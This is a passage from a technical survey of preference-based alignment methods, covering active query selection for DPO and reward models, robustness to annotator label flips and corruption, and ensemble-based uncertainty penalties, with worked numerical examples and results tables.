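Ji and colleagues also adapted APPO to DPO in a practical method called ADPO. It goes through a batch of existing pairs, requests labels for those whose winner the model cannot confidently predict, and trains on the model's own predictions for the rest. It therefore tends to skip the pairs that Muldrew and colleagues' rule would choose. On a dataset of 62,000 pairs, ADPO used about half as many labels as ordinary DPO and scored 0.35% higher on a set of standard benchmarks. However, the main comparison is with DPO trained on all the labels, and DPO trained on a random half might have done nearly as well. ADPO also trains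 on the model's confident predictions even when they are wrong.

### A bound that depends on the pairs

Zhao and Jun instead aim to predict the correct winner of every pair in the pool with probability at least 1 − δ. A pair then needs labels only until the confidence interval for its reward difference excludes zero. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.4 for another. Das and colleagues' rule would select the first pair because its interval is five times as wide, even though its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimate from the half-width of the interval. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.2, so this rule selects the second.

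Their other algorithm spreads its answers over the pool by experimental design and drops pairs as their winners become clear. The leading term in its number of answers is proportional, up to logarithms, to

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (z·θ*)²,

where λ gives each pair's share of the answers, H(λ) is the resulting average information matrix and θ* is the vector of true reward weights. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's reward difference remains under that allocation, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. Worst-case bounds have no such denominator, so they give the same figure for a pool of obvious winners as for a pool of near-ties.

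Zhao and Jun illustrate the possible saving with d pairs that each test a separate feature. The reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small value, ε. Asking about the pair with the widest interval spreads the questions almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² answers. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² because it stops asking about the easy pairs. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 answers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

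They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no method that works on all such problems can improve on the leading term by more than a constant factor. This constant grows about 30-fold as the largest reward difference in the pool rises from 1 to 5. The remaining terms can be much larger than the leading one. With 10 features, 100 pairs, differences of up to 1 and δ = 5%, the formula for the warm-up phase alone requires more than three million answers. After its adaptive rounds, the algorithm must also collect new answers to all the questions from those rounds, because its confidence bound requires questions chosen without looking at the answers. In their synthetic tests, Zhao and Jun used a practical version that needed only 75 warm-up labels and reused earlier answers instead of collecting new ones.

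Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of the reward model affects the final language model. This matters for their goal of ranking all the responses, because a near-tie with a reward difference of 0.1 needs roughly 100 times as many answers as a pair with a difference of 1, yet getting it wrong lowers the policy's reward by at most 0.1. Correctly ordering two responses that the policy would never give helps even less. They defend the goal by arguing that a reward model that only identifies the best response may fail to distinguish the second from the third. Whether the finer ranking justifies the extra answers depends on how policy training uses it.

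### Active against random selection

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's human-labeled dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They trained only a linear reward model on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model, in batches of 50 labels, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and the other four baselines. D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly after that. Choosing the pairs predicted to be closest to a tie started slowly but later almost caught up with the greedy rule.

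The trained reward models then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models generally rated the greedy rule's picks higher, though some confidence intervals for the difference included zero. This is closer to a test of policy quality, but the study did not train a policy on the rewards.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measured both reward accuracy and policy quality. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and a language-model judge decided which was better. The researchers trained a reward model and, separately, a DPO policy on the same labels, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model. The gains below are in percentage points over that starting model.

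| Selection rule | Pair it looks for | Gain in reward accuracy | Mean gain of the policy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain winner | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two plausible best responses | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| DRTS | One plausible best and one plausible worst | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

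Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 2 points in reward accuracy and 0.8 points in the policy score as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a reward model about as good as random selection, but a clearly worse policy. The two rules Melikidze and colleagues introduced, which select for large gaps, did better than random selection on both measures. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better policies than 60,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs.

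The way DPO learns suggests a reason. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every label has a weight of 0.5. If a response wins with probability p, the average update towards it is proportional to p − 0.5, which is 0.4 for a response that wins 90% of the time and zero for a tie. Labels on a tied pair may show that the responses are equally good, but on average they don't move the policy towards either one. One extreme baseline paired responses from the 0.6-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred, without asking an annotator. The DPO policy gained 13.7 points, more than with any other rule, but reward accuracy rose by only 10.0.

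Random selection did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods, but only with large datasets. The advantage of large gaps therefore depends partly on the training method. The reported reduction in labelling also doesn't account for the computation needed to generate 30 responses to every prompt.

Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for active selection in online DPO. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, comparing the entropy-and-difference rule with random selection at the same number of labels. The labels came from reward models or versions of GPT-5. The table shows how often the trained policy beat its starting point in the harmlessness tests with the two stronger judges, averaged over three runs. The judge that supplied the labels also judged the results.

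| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in benchmark accuracy, random | Change in benchmark accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
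| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Random selection has the higher win rate in five of the six rows. With two weaker reward models as judges, active selection sometimes had a much higher average, mainly because some of the random runs collapsed. Win rates are unreliable in those cases, since in one run Gemma-2B ended up returning only empty responses and still "won" more than 70% of its comparisons. When one of these weaker models was the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with random selection and almost none with active selection, so the active rule may help stabilise training that is prone to collapse.

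Active selection also took 181 seconds per round of labelling and training, compared with 9 for random selection. That is a strong objection when a program supplies the labels. If specialists had to read every pair, three minutes of computing would hardly matter, and the main problem would be that active selection had no benefit.

Oh and colleagues' rule and the successful rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* both select for large gaps, but their results differed, probably because Oh and colleagues' gaps were smaller and less accurately estimated. Oh and colleagues used the rewards implied by the policy, which are zero for every response when training starts, and chose among responses from a single model. Melikidze and colleagues estimated the gaps with a separately trained ensemble and chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality.

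Neither study with policy training used human labels, and Zhao and Jun's human labels came from a stored dataset. The experiments therefore don't show whether active selection saves effort when people judge a model's new responses. They give some support to the greedy rule for learning an accurate reward model. For DPO, choosing pairs by uncertainty alone looks like a mistake, and random selection is the baseline any other rule should beat.

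### Choosing the annotator as well

The information in an answer also depends on who gives it. One simple model of expertise multiplies the reward difference by a scale s for each annotator, so that the annotator chooses the better response with probability p = σ(s × difference). Annotators with a larger s answer more consistently. The Fisher information that an answer provides about the reward difference is s²p(1 − p).

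| Reward difference | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

For close pairs, the most consistent annotator is by far the most informative. When the difference is 5, that annotator would choose the same response almost every time, so the least consistent annotator is more informative. Choosing the pair before the annotator can therefore miss the best combination.

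In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Liu, Shi and Sun select conversations and annotators together using a D-optimal criterion, then use the fitted reward to choose a pessimistic policy. They prove that the joint design is asymptotically D-optimal, meaning that the volume of uncertainty about the reward weights approaches the smallest achievable as the number of labels grows. Selecting just the conversations or just the annotators matches it only in very rare cases.

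The table assumes that each annotator's scale is known. A real project would have to estimate it, for example by giving several people the same pairs, and those labels would use part of the same budget. For a reward difference of 1, an annotator with s = 2 provides about twice as much information per answer as one with s = 1, so the more consistent annotator is worth hiring only if their answers cost less than about twice as much as the other's.

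## Annotator noise and wrong preference models

Annotators differ in more than their consistency. They also click on the wrong answer and disagree about what counts as good. If clinicians' comparisons of sepsis patients look wrong, there are at least five possible explanations:

- Two patients did about equally well, so a clinician could have answered either way. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes this randomness.
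- A clinician sometimes picks the wrong patient by accident, equally often for every pair. These are random label flips.
- Faulty software or a malicious annotator changes the answers about a particular group of patients. This is systematic corruption.
- One clinician cares most about survival and another about side effects, so the annotators differ.
- The answers form a cycle, so no single reward function can describe them.

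The proofs for FREEHAND, REGIME and Sim-OPRL allow only for the randomness in the assumed preference model. The "robustness" ticks in Pace and colleagues' table have a narrower meaning that doesn't cover bad answers. P2R accepts any known function that turns reward differences into probabilities, so it can handle flipped answers if their frequency is known.

PbOP can handle an unknown flip rate below 50% because it fits the preference probabilities directly. Uniform flips pull every probability towards 50% but never past it, so the same policies still win, provided its function class includes the altered probabilities. PbOP also allows preferences to form cycles. If each question goes to a random member of a group of annotators who disagree, PbOP looks for the policy that the group as a whole prefers. No method described so far has a guarantee against systematic corruption.

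### What random flips cost

Suppose A would beat B with probability p, and a fraction e of the answers are flipped. A then wins the recorded comparison with probability

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

Flips make q less sensitive to the reward difference, by a factor of 1 − 2e, and they also change the sampling noise. To estimate the difference as precisely as before, the number of answers has to grow by a factor of

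q(1 − q) / ((1 − 2e)² · p(1 − p)).

| Flip rate | Even pair (p = 0.5) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.9 | 46 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 15.6 | 134 |

For an even pair, the factor is 1/(1 − 2e)². It is larger for clear pairs because false wins created by flips outnumber the worse item's rare real wins. At p = 0.99, the worse item wins one in 100 comparisons without flips, and a 10% flip rate adds about ten false wins.

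These figures assume that the developer knows the flip rate and accounts for it. Otherwise, collecting more answers doesn't remove the error. With 10% flips, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit for the p = 0.99 pair converges to a reward difference of 2.1 instead of 4.6, and it can't converge to more than 2.2 for any pair. The confidence set shrinks around the wrong value, so pessimism doesn't reliably protect against the error.

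### Errors on close pairs

Uniform label flips strengthen the case for asking about close pairs. With 10% flips, a pair with p = 0.5 gives 4.6 times as much Fisher information as a pair with p = 0.9, up from 2.8 times without flips.

But people may make most of their mistakes on pairs that are hard to tell apart. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier human experiments in which annotators struggled to compare similar segments. If annotators flip 30% of their answers on even pairs (p = 0.5) and none at p = 0.9, the information from an even pair falls from 0.25 to 0.04, less than half the 0.09 from the clearer pair. A rule that selects predicted ties would then collect the least reliable answers. A project should therefore have annotators answer some close pairs and some clear pairs twice before choosing a selection rule.

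Uniform flips cause a different problem for rules meant to find a DPO policy's confident mistakes. Suppose the policy picks the right winner in 99% of the pairs it is confident about, and annotators flip 10% of their answers. The recorded answer will contradict the policy in 10.8% of these pairs. DPO gives the contradicting labels the largest weights, even though 92% of them will be flips.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

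Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the DPO loss so that the flips cancel on average. If L is the loss for the recorded answer and L′ the loss for the opposite answer, their method, rDPO, minimises

((1 − e)·L − e·L′) / (1 − 2e).

With 10% of labels flipped, the corrected loss is 1.125 L − 0.125 L′, where L is the DPO loss for the recorded answer and L′ is the loss for the opposite answer. The recorded answer is the true one 90% of the time, so averaging over correct and flipped labels gives exactly the DPO loss without flips.

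An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, combines the two losses as (1 − e)L + eL′. This keeps the policy from becoming too confident but doesn't remove the bias. With 10% of labels flipped, conservative DPO stops updating once the policy gives the recorded winner a 90% chance. At that point, DPO still updates with a weight of 0.1 and rDPO with a weight of 0.225.

rDPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to the weight of every label, including flipped ones. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the average update goes in the right direction. But because the weight never falls to zero, a flexible network that sees each pair only once could keep raising the recorded winner's relative probability without limit. The theory avoids this by bounding the parameters.

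For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the suboptimality gap after n comparisons is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), leaving out factors for coverage and the slope of the preference curve. This result requires the starting model's responses to cover every feature direction. Guaranteeing the same gap with noisy labels takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40%. The actual increase can be larger on clear pairs, as the table shows, because this factor compares two worst-case bounds. For neural policies, their bound on the parameter error includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data.

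In their main test, GPT-2-large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels in the 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 training steps, the mean rewards were:

| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO without flips | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
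| rDPO | 0.99 |

The same correction works for a separate reward model. With PPO, it raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 without flips. These tests match the theory's assumptions unusually well, because the flips were random, their rate was known and the close pairs had been removed. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate by cross-validation.

Distributionally robust training looks for a policy that would still do well if the mix of recorded pairs were somewhat different, and it doesn't need a flip rate. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this idea to explain why DPO is more robust to unreliable individual responses than to flipped pairs. Its method, Dr. DPO, adds a parameter β′ that controls how much weight different pairs get in training. The default value of 1 worked well in the paper's experiments, but other datasets may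 need a search over values. The paper also finds that lowering DPO's own β makes it more stable on uncertain data but weakens the KL penalty.

### Systematic corruption

A correction based on an average flip rate fails if the wrong answers are concentrated in one part of the data. In the three-treatment dataset, only three of the 103 comparisons involve treatment C. Someone who could alter 3% of the answers could change all three, and the false answers would agree with one another.

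Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow for such an attacker, who inspects the data first and may change any fraction ε of the records, including the answers and the trajectories' features. They assume that the clean answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their approach has three parts.

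1. Fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. The program keeps the share 1 − ε of the answers that the current reward model finds most likely, refits the model to them, and repeats until the fit barely improves. It first filters out suspicious features.
2. Build a confidence set around the fitted reward.
3. Find a pessimistic policy with an offline algorithm that tolerates corrupted records.

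If the data covers every feature direction well, the algorithm can skip the confidence set, and its guaranteed gap shrinks almost in proportion to ε. Under two other coverage conditions, the guaranteed gap shrinks like √ε or, for small ε, like ε^(1/4). More data cannot reduce the guaranteed gap below these levels, because the attacker can corrupt the same fraction of a larger dataset.

The √ε bound is of order H²·d^(3/2)·√ε. With ten steps, ten features and 1% corruption, that is about 316, ignoring constants. The features and weights in this setting limit total reward to between about −32 and 32, so the bound gives no useful assurance. The version with ε^(1/4) calls the robust offline algorithm on the order of H^(3/2)·d⁵/ε³ times, or about three trillion in the same example. Mandal and colleagues show that some protection against an attacker is possible in principle, but a hospital would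 do better to find out where the bad answers came from.

### Filtering suspect answers

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for robots that learn from live interaction. It also looks for answers to which the reward model assigns a low probability. It keeps answers with a loss below one threshold, reverses those above a second, higher threshold, and discards the rest. The idea is that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.

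The lower threshold comes from a bound on the loss of a flipped label. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each of them a probability of at least e^(−ρ), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A flipped label therefore has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and its loss is at least about −log ρ + ρ/2. For ρ = 0.1, this is 2.35. RIME adds a margin that depends on how much the losses vary, and reduces this margin as training goes on.

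This separates good labels from bad ones only if ρ is below log 2 (about 0.69). A predicted tie has a loss of 0.69 whichever item wins, so no threshold can identify a flipped answer. On clearer pairs, filtering can also remove honest answers. If A beats B in 90% of comparisons with no mistakes, discarding the least likely 10% of answers leaves A winning every remaining comparison and exaggerates its reward.

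Reversing labels is riskier still, because it depends on how accurate the reward model is. If 10% of labels are flipped and the model identifies the true winner 99% of the time, about 92% of the labels that contradict it are flips. If the model is right only 80% of the time, that share falls to about 31%, so reversing all of those labels would do more harm than good. RIME reduces this risk by setting a high threshold for reversal. It also trains the reward model before any labels arrive, using a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues report that RIME outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks with randomly flipped labels.

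### Ties and skipped questions

Annotators can avoid some errors if they don't have to choose a winner. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested this with several kinds of simulated annotator. One always chose correctly, one followed the Bradley-Terry model, and one flipped 10% of its answers. Others declared close pairs equal, skipped pairs in which neither segment did well, or gave more weight to the end of each segment.

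Two preference-based algorithms, PEBBLE and a version of PPO, often performed poorly with the Bradley-Terry and error-prone annotators. The reward model assumes exactly the kind of randomness that the Bradley-Terry annotator has, so a correct model can evidently still learn badly from a limited number of noisy answers. Label smoothing, the idea behind conservative DPO, didn't help with flipped labels.

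On a hard task with a four-legged robot, annotators who could declare ties or skip pairs were more useful than the one that always chose correctly. This is probably because a forced choice between two nearly equal segments trains the reward model in the same way as a clear win, whereas a tie label pulls the predicted difference towards zero. In the same task, choosing queries by uncertainty produced more ties than other selection methods but still led to higher returns. Queries about close pairs can therefore be useful if annotators are allowed to label them as ties.

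CLARIFY, by contrast, is designed to avoid close pairs. It works with stored trajectories and an annotator who skips pairs whose segments are too similar.

1. Train a network to represent each segment as a point. Segments that annotators could easily tell apart should be far from each other, and segments that they skipped should be close together.
2. Use the answers to place preferred segments near other preferred segments, and rejected ones near other rejected ones. This step combines two answered questions at a time, so n answers provide on the order of n² training examples.
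3. Favour new pairs at distances where clear answers have been more common than skips.
4. Among the remaining pairs, ask about those on which the reward models disagree most.

Mu and colleagues compared CLARIFY with OPRL and other offline methods on seven Meta-World tasks and two locomotion tasks, with a program that skipped close pairs. CLARIFY had the highest score in 17 of the 18 combinations of task and skip rate. These are the average success rates on the Meta-World tasks:

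| Skip rate | OPRL | CLARIFY | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 57.8% | 87.0% |
| 0.7 | 40.3% | 54.6% | 87.0% |

Mu and colleagues also report better results with real annotators, who found the clips in CLARIFY's pairs easier to tell apart. CLARIFY's advantage should be smallest when skipping a pair takes almost no effort, as when an annotator can see at a glance that two clips are alike.

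Skipping can also bias the reward model. Suppose an annotator's impression of a reward difference equals the true difference plus the random noise implied by the Bradley-Terry model, and the annotator skips whenever the impression is between −1 and 1. For a true difference of 1, the better item wins 81% of the answered comparisons instead of the 73% expected without skipping. A model fitted to those answers alone would estimate the difference as 1.43.

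### Wrong link functions and the defence of Bradley-Terry

The link function is the curve that turns a reward difference into a probability. Ignoring flips means using the wrong link function, which can change which policy looks best. Suppose treatment 1 always gives a medium result, worth 1 point. Treatment 2 gives a good result, worth 6 points, a quarter of the time and a bad result, worth 0, otherwise. Treatment 2 is better because it averages 1.5 points. If people compare good results with medium ones and medium results with bad ones, and 10% of the answers are flipped, the Bradley-Terry estimates are 0.78 for a medium result and 2.92 for a good one, with a bad result still at 0. Treatment 2 then averages 0.73, so treatment 1 looks better at 0.78.

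The order of the three results is still correct, so the error comes from the sizes of the differences. The best defence of the Bradley-Terry model is that many uses, such as picking the best of eight responses, need only the order. If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and the model fits a separate reward to each response, it orders the responses by their total number of wins. With enough answers, this order is correct for any link function that depends only on the reward difference and gives the better response a higher chance of winning.

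The defence is weaker when pairs are chosen unevenly, as they are in active selection. Suppose response X is 6 points better than Z, and people compare the two directly. Response Y is only 5 points better than Z, but people compare Y and Z only with a response halfway between them. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the fit puts X 2.2 points above Z and Y 3.3 points above Z, so it wrongly ranks Y above X. Flips compress large differences the most, so X's lead, which is measured directly, shrinks more than Y's, which is measured in two smaller steps.

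### DPO with too small a policy class

When no available policy can represent the true preferences, the policy that DPO learns also depends on which pairs are compared, because DPO is then fitting a wrong model by maximum likelihood.

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and the reference gives them equal probability. The available policies can only have implied rewards of 0, θ and 2θ for A, B and C, so none of them can make B the most likely response. With β = 1 and unlimited answers, the result depends on how often each pair appears:

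| Method | Pairs in the data | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90% A with B, 10% B with C | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| DPO | 10% A with B, 90% B with C | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| RLHF with a correct reward model | Either | 23% | 32% | 45% |

In the second row, DPO gives the worst response the highest probability, although every answer followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The mix of pairs doesn't affect RLHF here, because its reward model is correct. Fresh sampling changes the mix for DPO, but Shi and colleagues showed that this doesn't always close the gap to RLHF.

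### Pooled disagreement and cycles

Suppose six in ten clinicians firmly prefer treatment A and the others firmly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model fit to the pooled answers gives A a log-odds lead of 0.41, the same as if a single undecided clinician had chosen A 60% of the time. Collecting more answers from random clinicians cannot distinguish the two cases. Asking the same clinicians about similar pairs again would, but only if the dataset records who gave each answer. Liu and colleagues include differences among annotators in their research agenda for statisticians.

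Pooling annotators' preferences can also create a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. For example, if three equally large groups of clinicians rank the treatments A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the clinicians prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The apparent winner then depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards are all equal. If they compare A with B more often than the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last.

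Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that such cases call for a model without rewards. They also mention that Bradley-Terry reward models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice. This is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, because even a perfect model would predict only 70% of annotators' choices correctly if they chose the better response 70% of the time.

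### Looking for a policy that no other beats

A general preference model takes two responses and directly predicts the chance that the first one wins. Ye and colleagues use it to define a game between two policies. The first policy tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

P(π₁ beats π₂) − β·KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β·KL(π₂‖π_ref).

Both policies are penalized for moving away from the reference. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. If the penalty is negligible, the resulting policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. In the cycle of three treatments, it picks one at random. In the case with a 60% majority, it always picks A, so the general model handles cycles but doesn't give the minority any more influence.

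The offline algorithm fits a preference function, keeps all functions whose predictions on the recorded pairs are close to the fitted one's, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over these functions and all rival policies. Its guaranteed gap shrinks like √(C/n), where C measures how well the n comparisons cover contests between the best policy and every possible rival. Covering all these contests is a much stronger requirement than covering one good policy. In the three-treatment dataset, a Bradley-Terry model can infer how treatments A and C compare from their records against B, but a general preference model cannot unless the treatments share features. For 100 responses without shared features, the general model must learn 4,950 probabilities, while the Bradley-Terry model must learn 99 reward differences.

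Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide such coverage for language models. They cite training runs in which the policy's responses became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as they were under the original model. Their online algorithm therefore collects new comparisons in rounds. In each round, one policy plays the equilibrium of the current preference model, while a second, the "enhancer", generates responses whose results against the first are most uncertain. People compare the two policies' responses, and the algorithm refits the preference model.

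The guarantee requires T rounds, where T is at least twice a measure of the preference class's complexity, and 18·T·log(2T𝒩/δ)/ε² comparisons in each round. With T = 20, a million candidate functions (𝒩), δ = 5% and ε = 0.1, the total is about 15 million comparisons. Even then, some policy might beat the resulting policy up to 60% of the time, before allowing for the penalty.

The practical version replaces the equilibrium calculation with self-play IPO, which learns from comparisons of the policy's own responses. For the enhancer, it draws four responses from the current policy and keeps the winner of a small tournament. The preference model is a language model that predicts which of two responses is better. The researchers randomise the order of the responses because the model may favour one position.

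With the same starting model and training data, this kind of preference model was 6.5 to 7 points more accurate than a Bradley-Terry reward model on reasoning questions, and within 2 points of it in the other categories. The gain on reasoning may arise because mistakes are easier to spot when two solutions are seen together, so it doesn't show that people's preferences contain cycles.

After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the online method beat one trained with offline IPO in 78% of comparisons. It scored 17.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.36 for offline IPO and 9.33 for offline DPO. The online method used fresh responses, which also help ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues didn't include online DPO in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from dropping the Bradley-Terry model.

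## What changes between the theorem and the working system

The guarantee for Ye and colleagues' algorithm does not cover the self-play version they ran. Most methods with proofs undergo similar changes when implemented. The implementation of Sim-OPRL contains four substitutions, several of which recur in other methods.

| In the theorem | In the program | Premise that is lost |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence set of all plausible models | A few trained networks | The set contains the true model with known probability |
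| Planning against the worst model in the set | Average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement | The planned value is no higher than the true value |
| All policies that could still be best | One trained policy for each reward model | The candidates include the best policy |
| A new choice after every answer | A batch of questions chosen together | Each question is the most uncertain one given all earlier answers |

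### Ensembles in place of confidence sets

*RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to estimate the uncertainty of reward models. These ensembles are usually small. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) uses only three networks to decide where a robot should explore.

Suppose M networks' estimates of a reward are independent, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low. The true value lies outside the range of the estimates if they are all too high or all too low, which has probability 2^(1−M).

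| Networks | Used by | Chance that the true value is outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yang and colleagues | 50% |
| 3 | Liang and colleagues | 25% |
| 5 | Pace and colleagues | 6.3% |
| 7 | Shin and colleagues | 1.6% |

A reward table for the sepsis task would have 11,520 entries, one for each state and combination of treatments. With five networks, about 720 of the true values would fall outside the range of the networks' predictions. A confidence set, by contrast, has to contain the entire true reward function with high probability.

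Real ensembles probably do worse, because their networks learn from the same answers and can make the same mistakes. Pace and colleagues train each network on a random resample, which contains about 59% of the distinct answers. Shin and colleagues rely on different random starting points, and Liang and colleagues also vary the training batches.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) compared how often image classifiers disagreed with how often they were wrong. On images unlike the training data, the classifiers were wrong about 68% of the time. Classifiers trained on different data disagreed on 70% of the images, close to the error rate. Those that differed only in their starting points or the order of the data disagreed on 59%, so their disagreement understated the error by about nine points.

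An alternative that takes less compute is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network to produce varying predictions. Shin and colleagues chose queries by how much these predictions disagreed, and got lower scores than with random queries on four of their five main tasks.

### Does disagreement track error?

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten reward models trained under identical conditions gave quite different scores to the same responses. The median variance for the preferred response was 3.81 on chat prompts and 5.14 on safety prompts, or a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this spread is harmless, because one model may score everything higher than another. But the difference between two responses' scores also varied across models, although much less on reasoning prompts.

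*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) concludes that such disagreement reflects meaningful differences in what the models have learned. For a penalty to be useful, the disagreement must also be large where the errors are large.

Evidence is mixed on whether disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble indicates error. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that the two were only weakly related when ensemble members shared most of their network. Its own shared-network ensembles captured uncertainty better, especially when it used the lowest score in the ensemble. The paper suggests that the difference comes from the tasks, since it used open-ended questions and the earlier work used summaries.

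Policy training makes the problem harder by moving responses away from the data. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) measured this with five-member ensembles. An ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly until the policy's KL divergence from the reference reached about 50. After that, the uncertainty was hardly any use for distinguishing good responses from those of over-optimised policies. The uncertainty of an ensemble trained to be more diverse rose gradually throughout training.

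*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) found that the calibration of image classifiers worsened as their disagreement grew, and worsened further on unfamiliar data. It also noted that checking calibration requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. A hospital could check its reward models against new answers about patients already in its records, but this would not measure the models' accuracy for patients treated under a new policy.

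*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) attributes part of the calibration problem to the Bradley-Terry loss, because it gives the same label to a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99%. The paper recommends the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability, to preserve that confidence. But the usual logarithmic loss also works with probabilities as labels, so recording annotators' confidence matters more than changing the loss.

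### A penalty in place of the worst case

Pace and colleagues train the final policy on

average predicted reward − λ_R·u_R − λ_T·u_T.

Here u_R is the largest gap between any two reward models' predictions. u_T is the largest gap between any two transition models' predictions, multiplied by the largest possible reward. The weights λ_R and λ_T determine how cautious the policy is.

If five reward models predict 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and u_R is 6. A weight λ_R of 0.1 gives a penalised value of 4.4, well above the lowest prediction of 2. A weight of 0.5 gives 2, and a weight of 1 gives −1, which is below all five predictions. Pace and colleagues set λ_R to 0.1 in the star and grid problems and to 1 in the sepsis task. They prove that the penalised value is a lower bound on the true value if the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

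The penalty can also be too large because it adds up disagreement step by step. Suppose two reward models differ by 1 on each of ten steps, but the first is higher on odd steps and the second on even steps. Both give the trajectory the same total reward, so planning against the worse of the two doesn't lower its estimated value, whereas the penalty with λ_R = 1 subtracts 10.

Differences in the overall level of the rewards can also distort the penalty. Suppose one model scores every action 3 points higher than another, and the two also disagree by +1 about action X and −1 about Y, but agree about Z. Their scores then differ by 4 for X, 2 for Y and 3 for Z, so Z gets a larger penalty than Y. Subtracting each model's average score on a fixed set of trajectories would remove the 3-point offset. The theory includes such a reference score, but the penalty as Pace and colleagues write it does not.

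Liang and colleagues add the ensemble's spread to the reward instead of subtracting it, and reduce this bonus as training continues. Their robot can act in the environment, so if the spread is misleading, new experience and feedback can correct it. An offline system that avoids an action because of a misleading penalty gets no such correction.

### Fewer candidates and larger batches

The proof requires the best policy to be among the candidates, but with five reward models, Sim-OPRL considers at most five candidate policies at a time. If any of twenty treatments could still be best, at least fifteen are missing from the next comparison. Retraining may bring some of them in, but nothing guarantees that the best one will be included.

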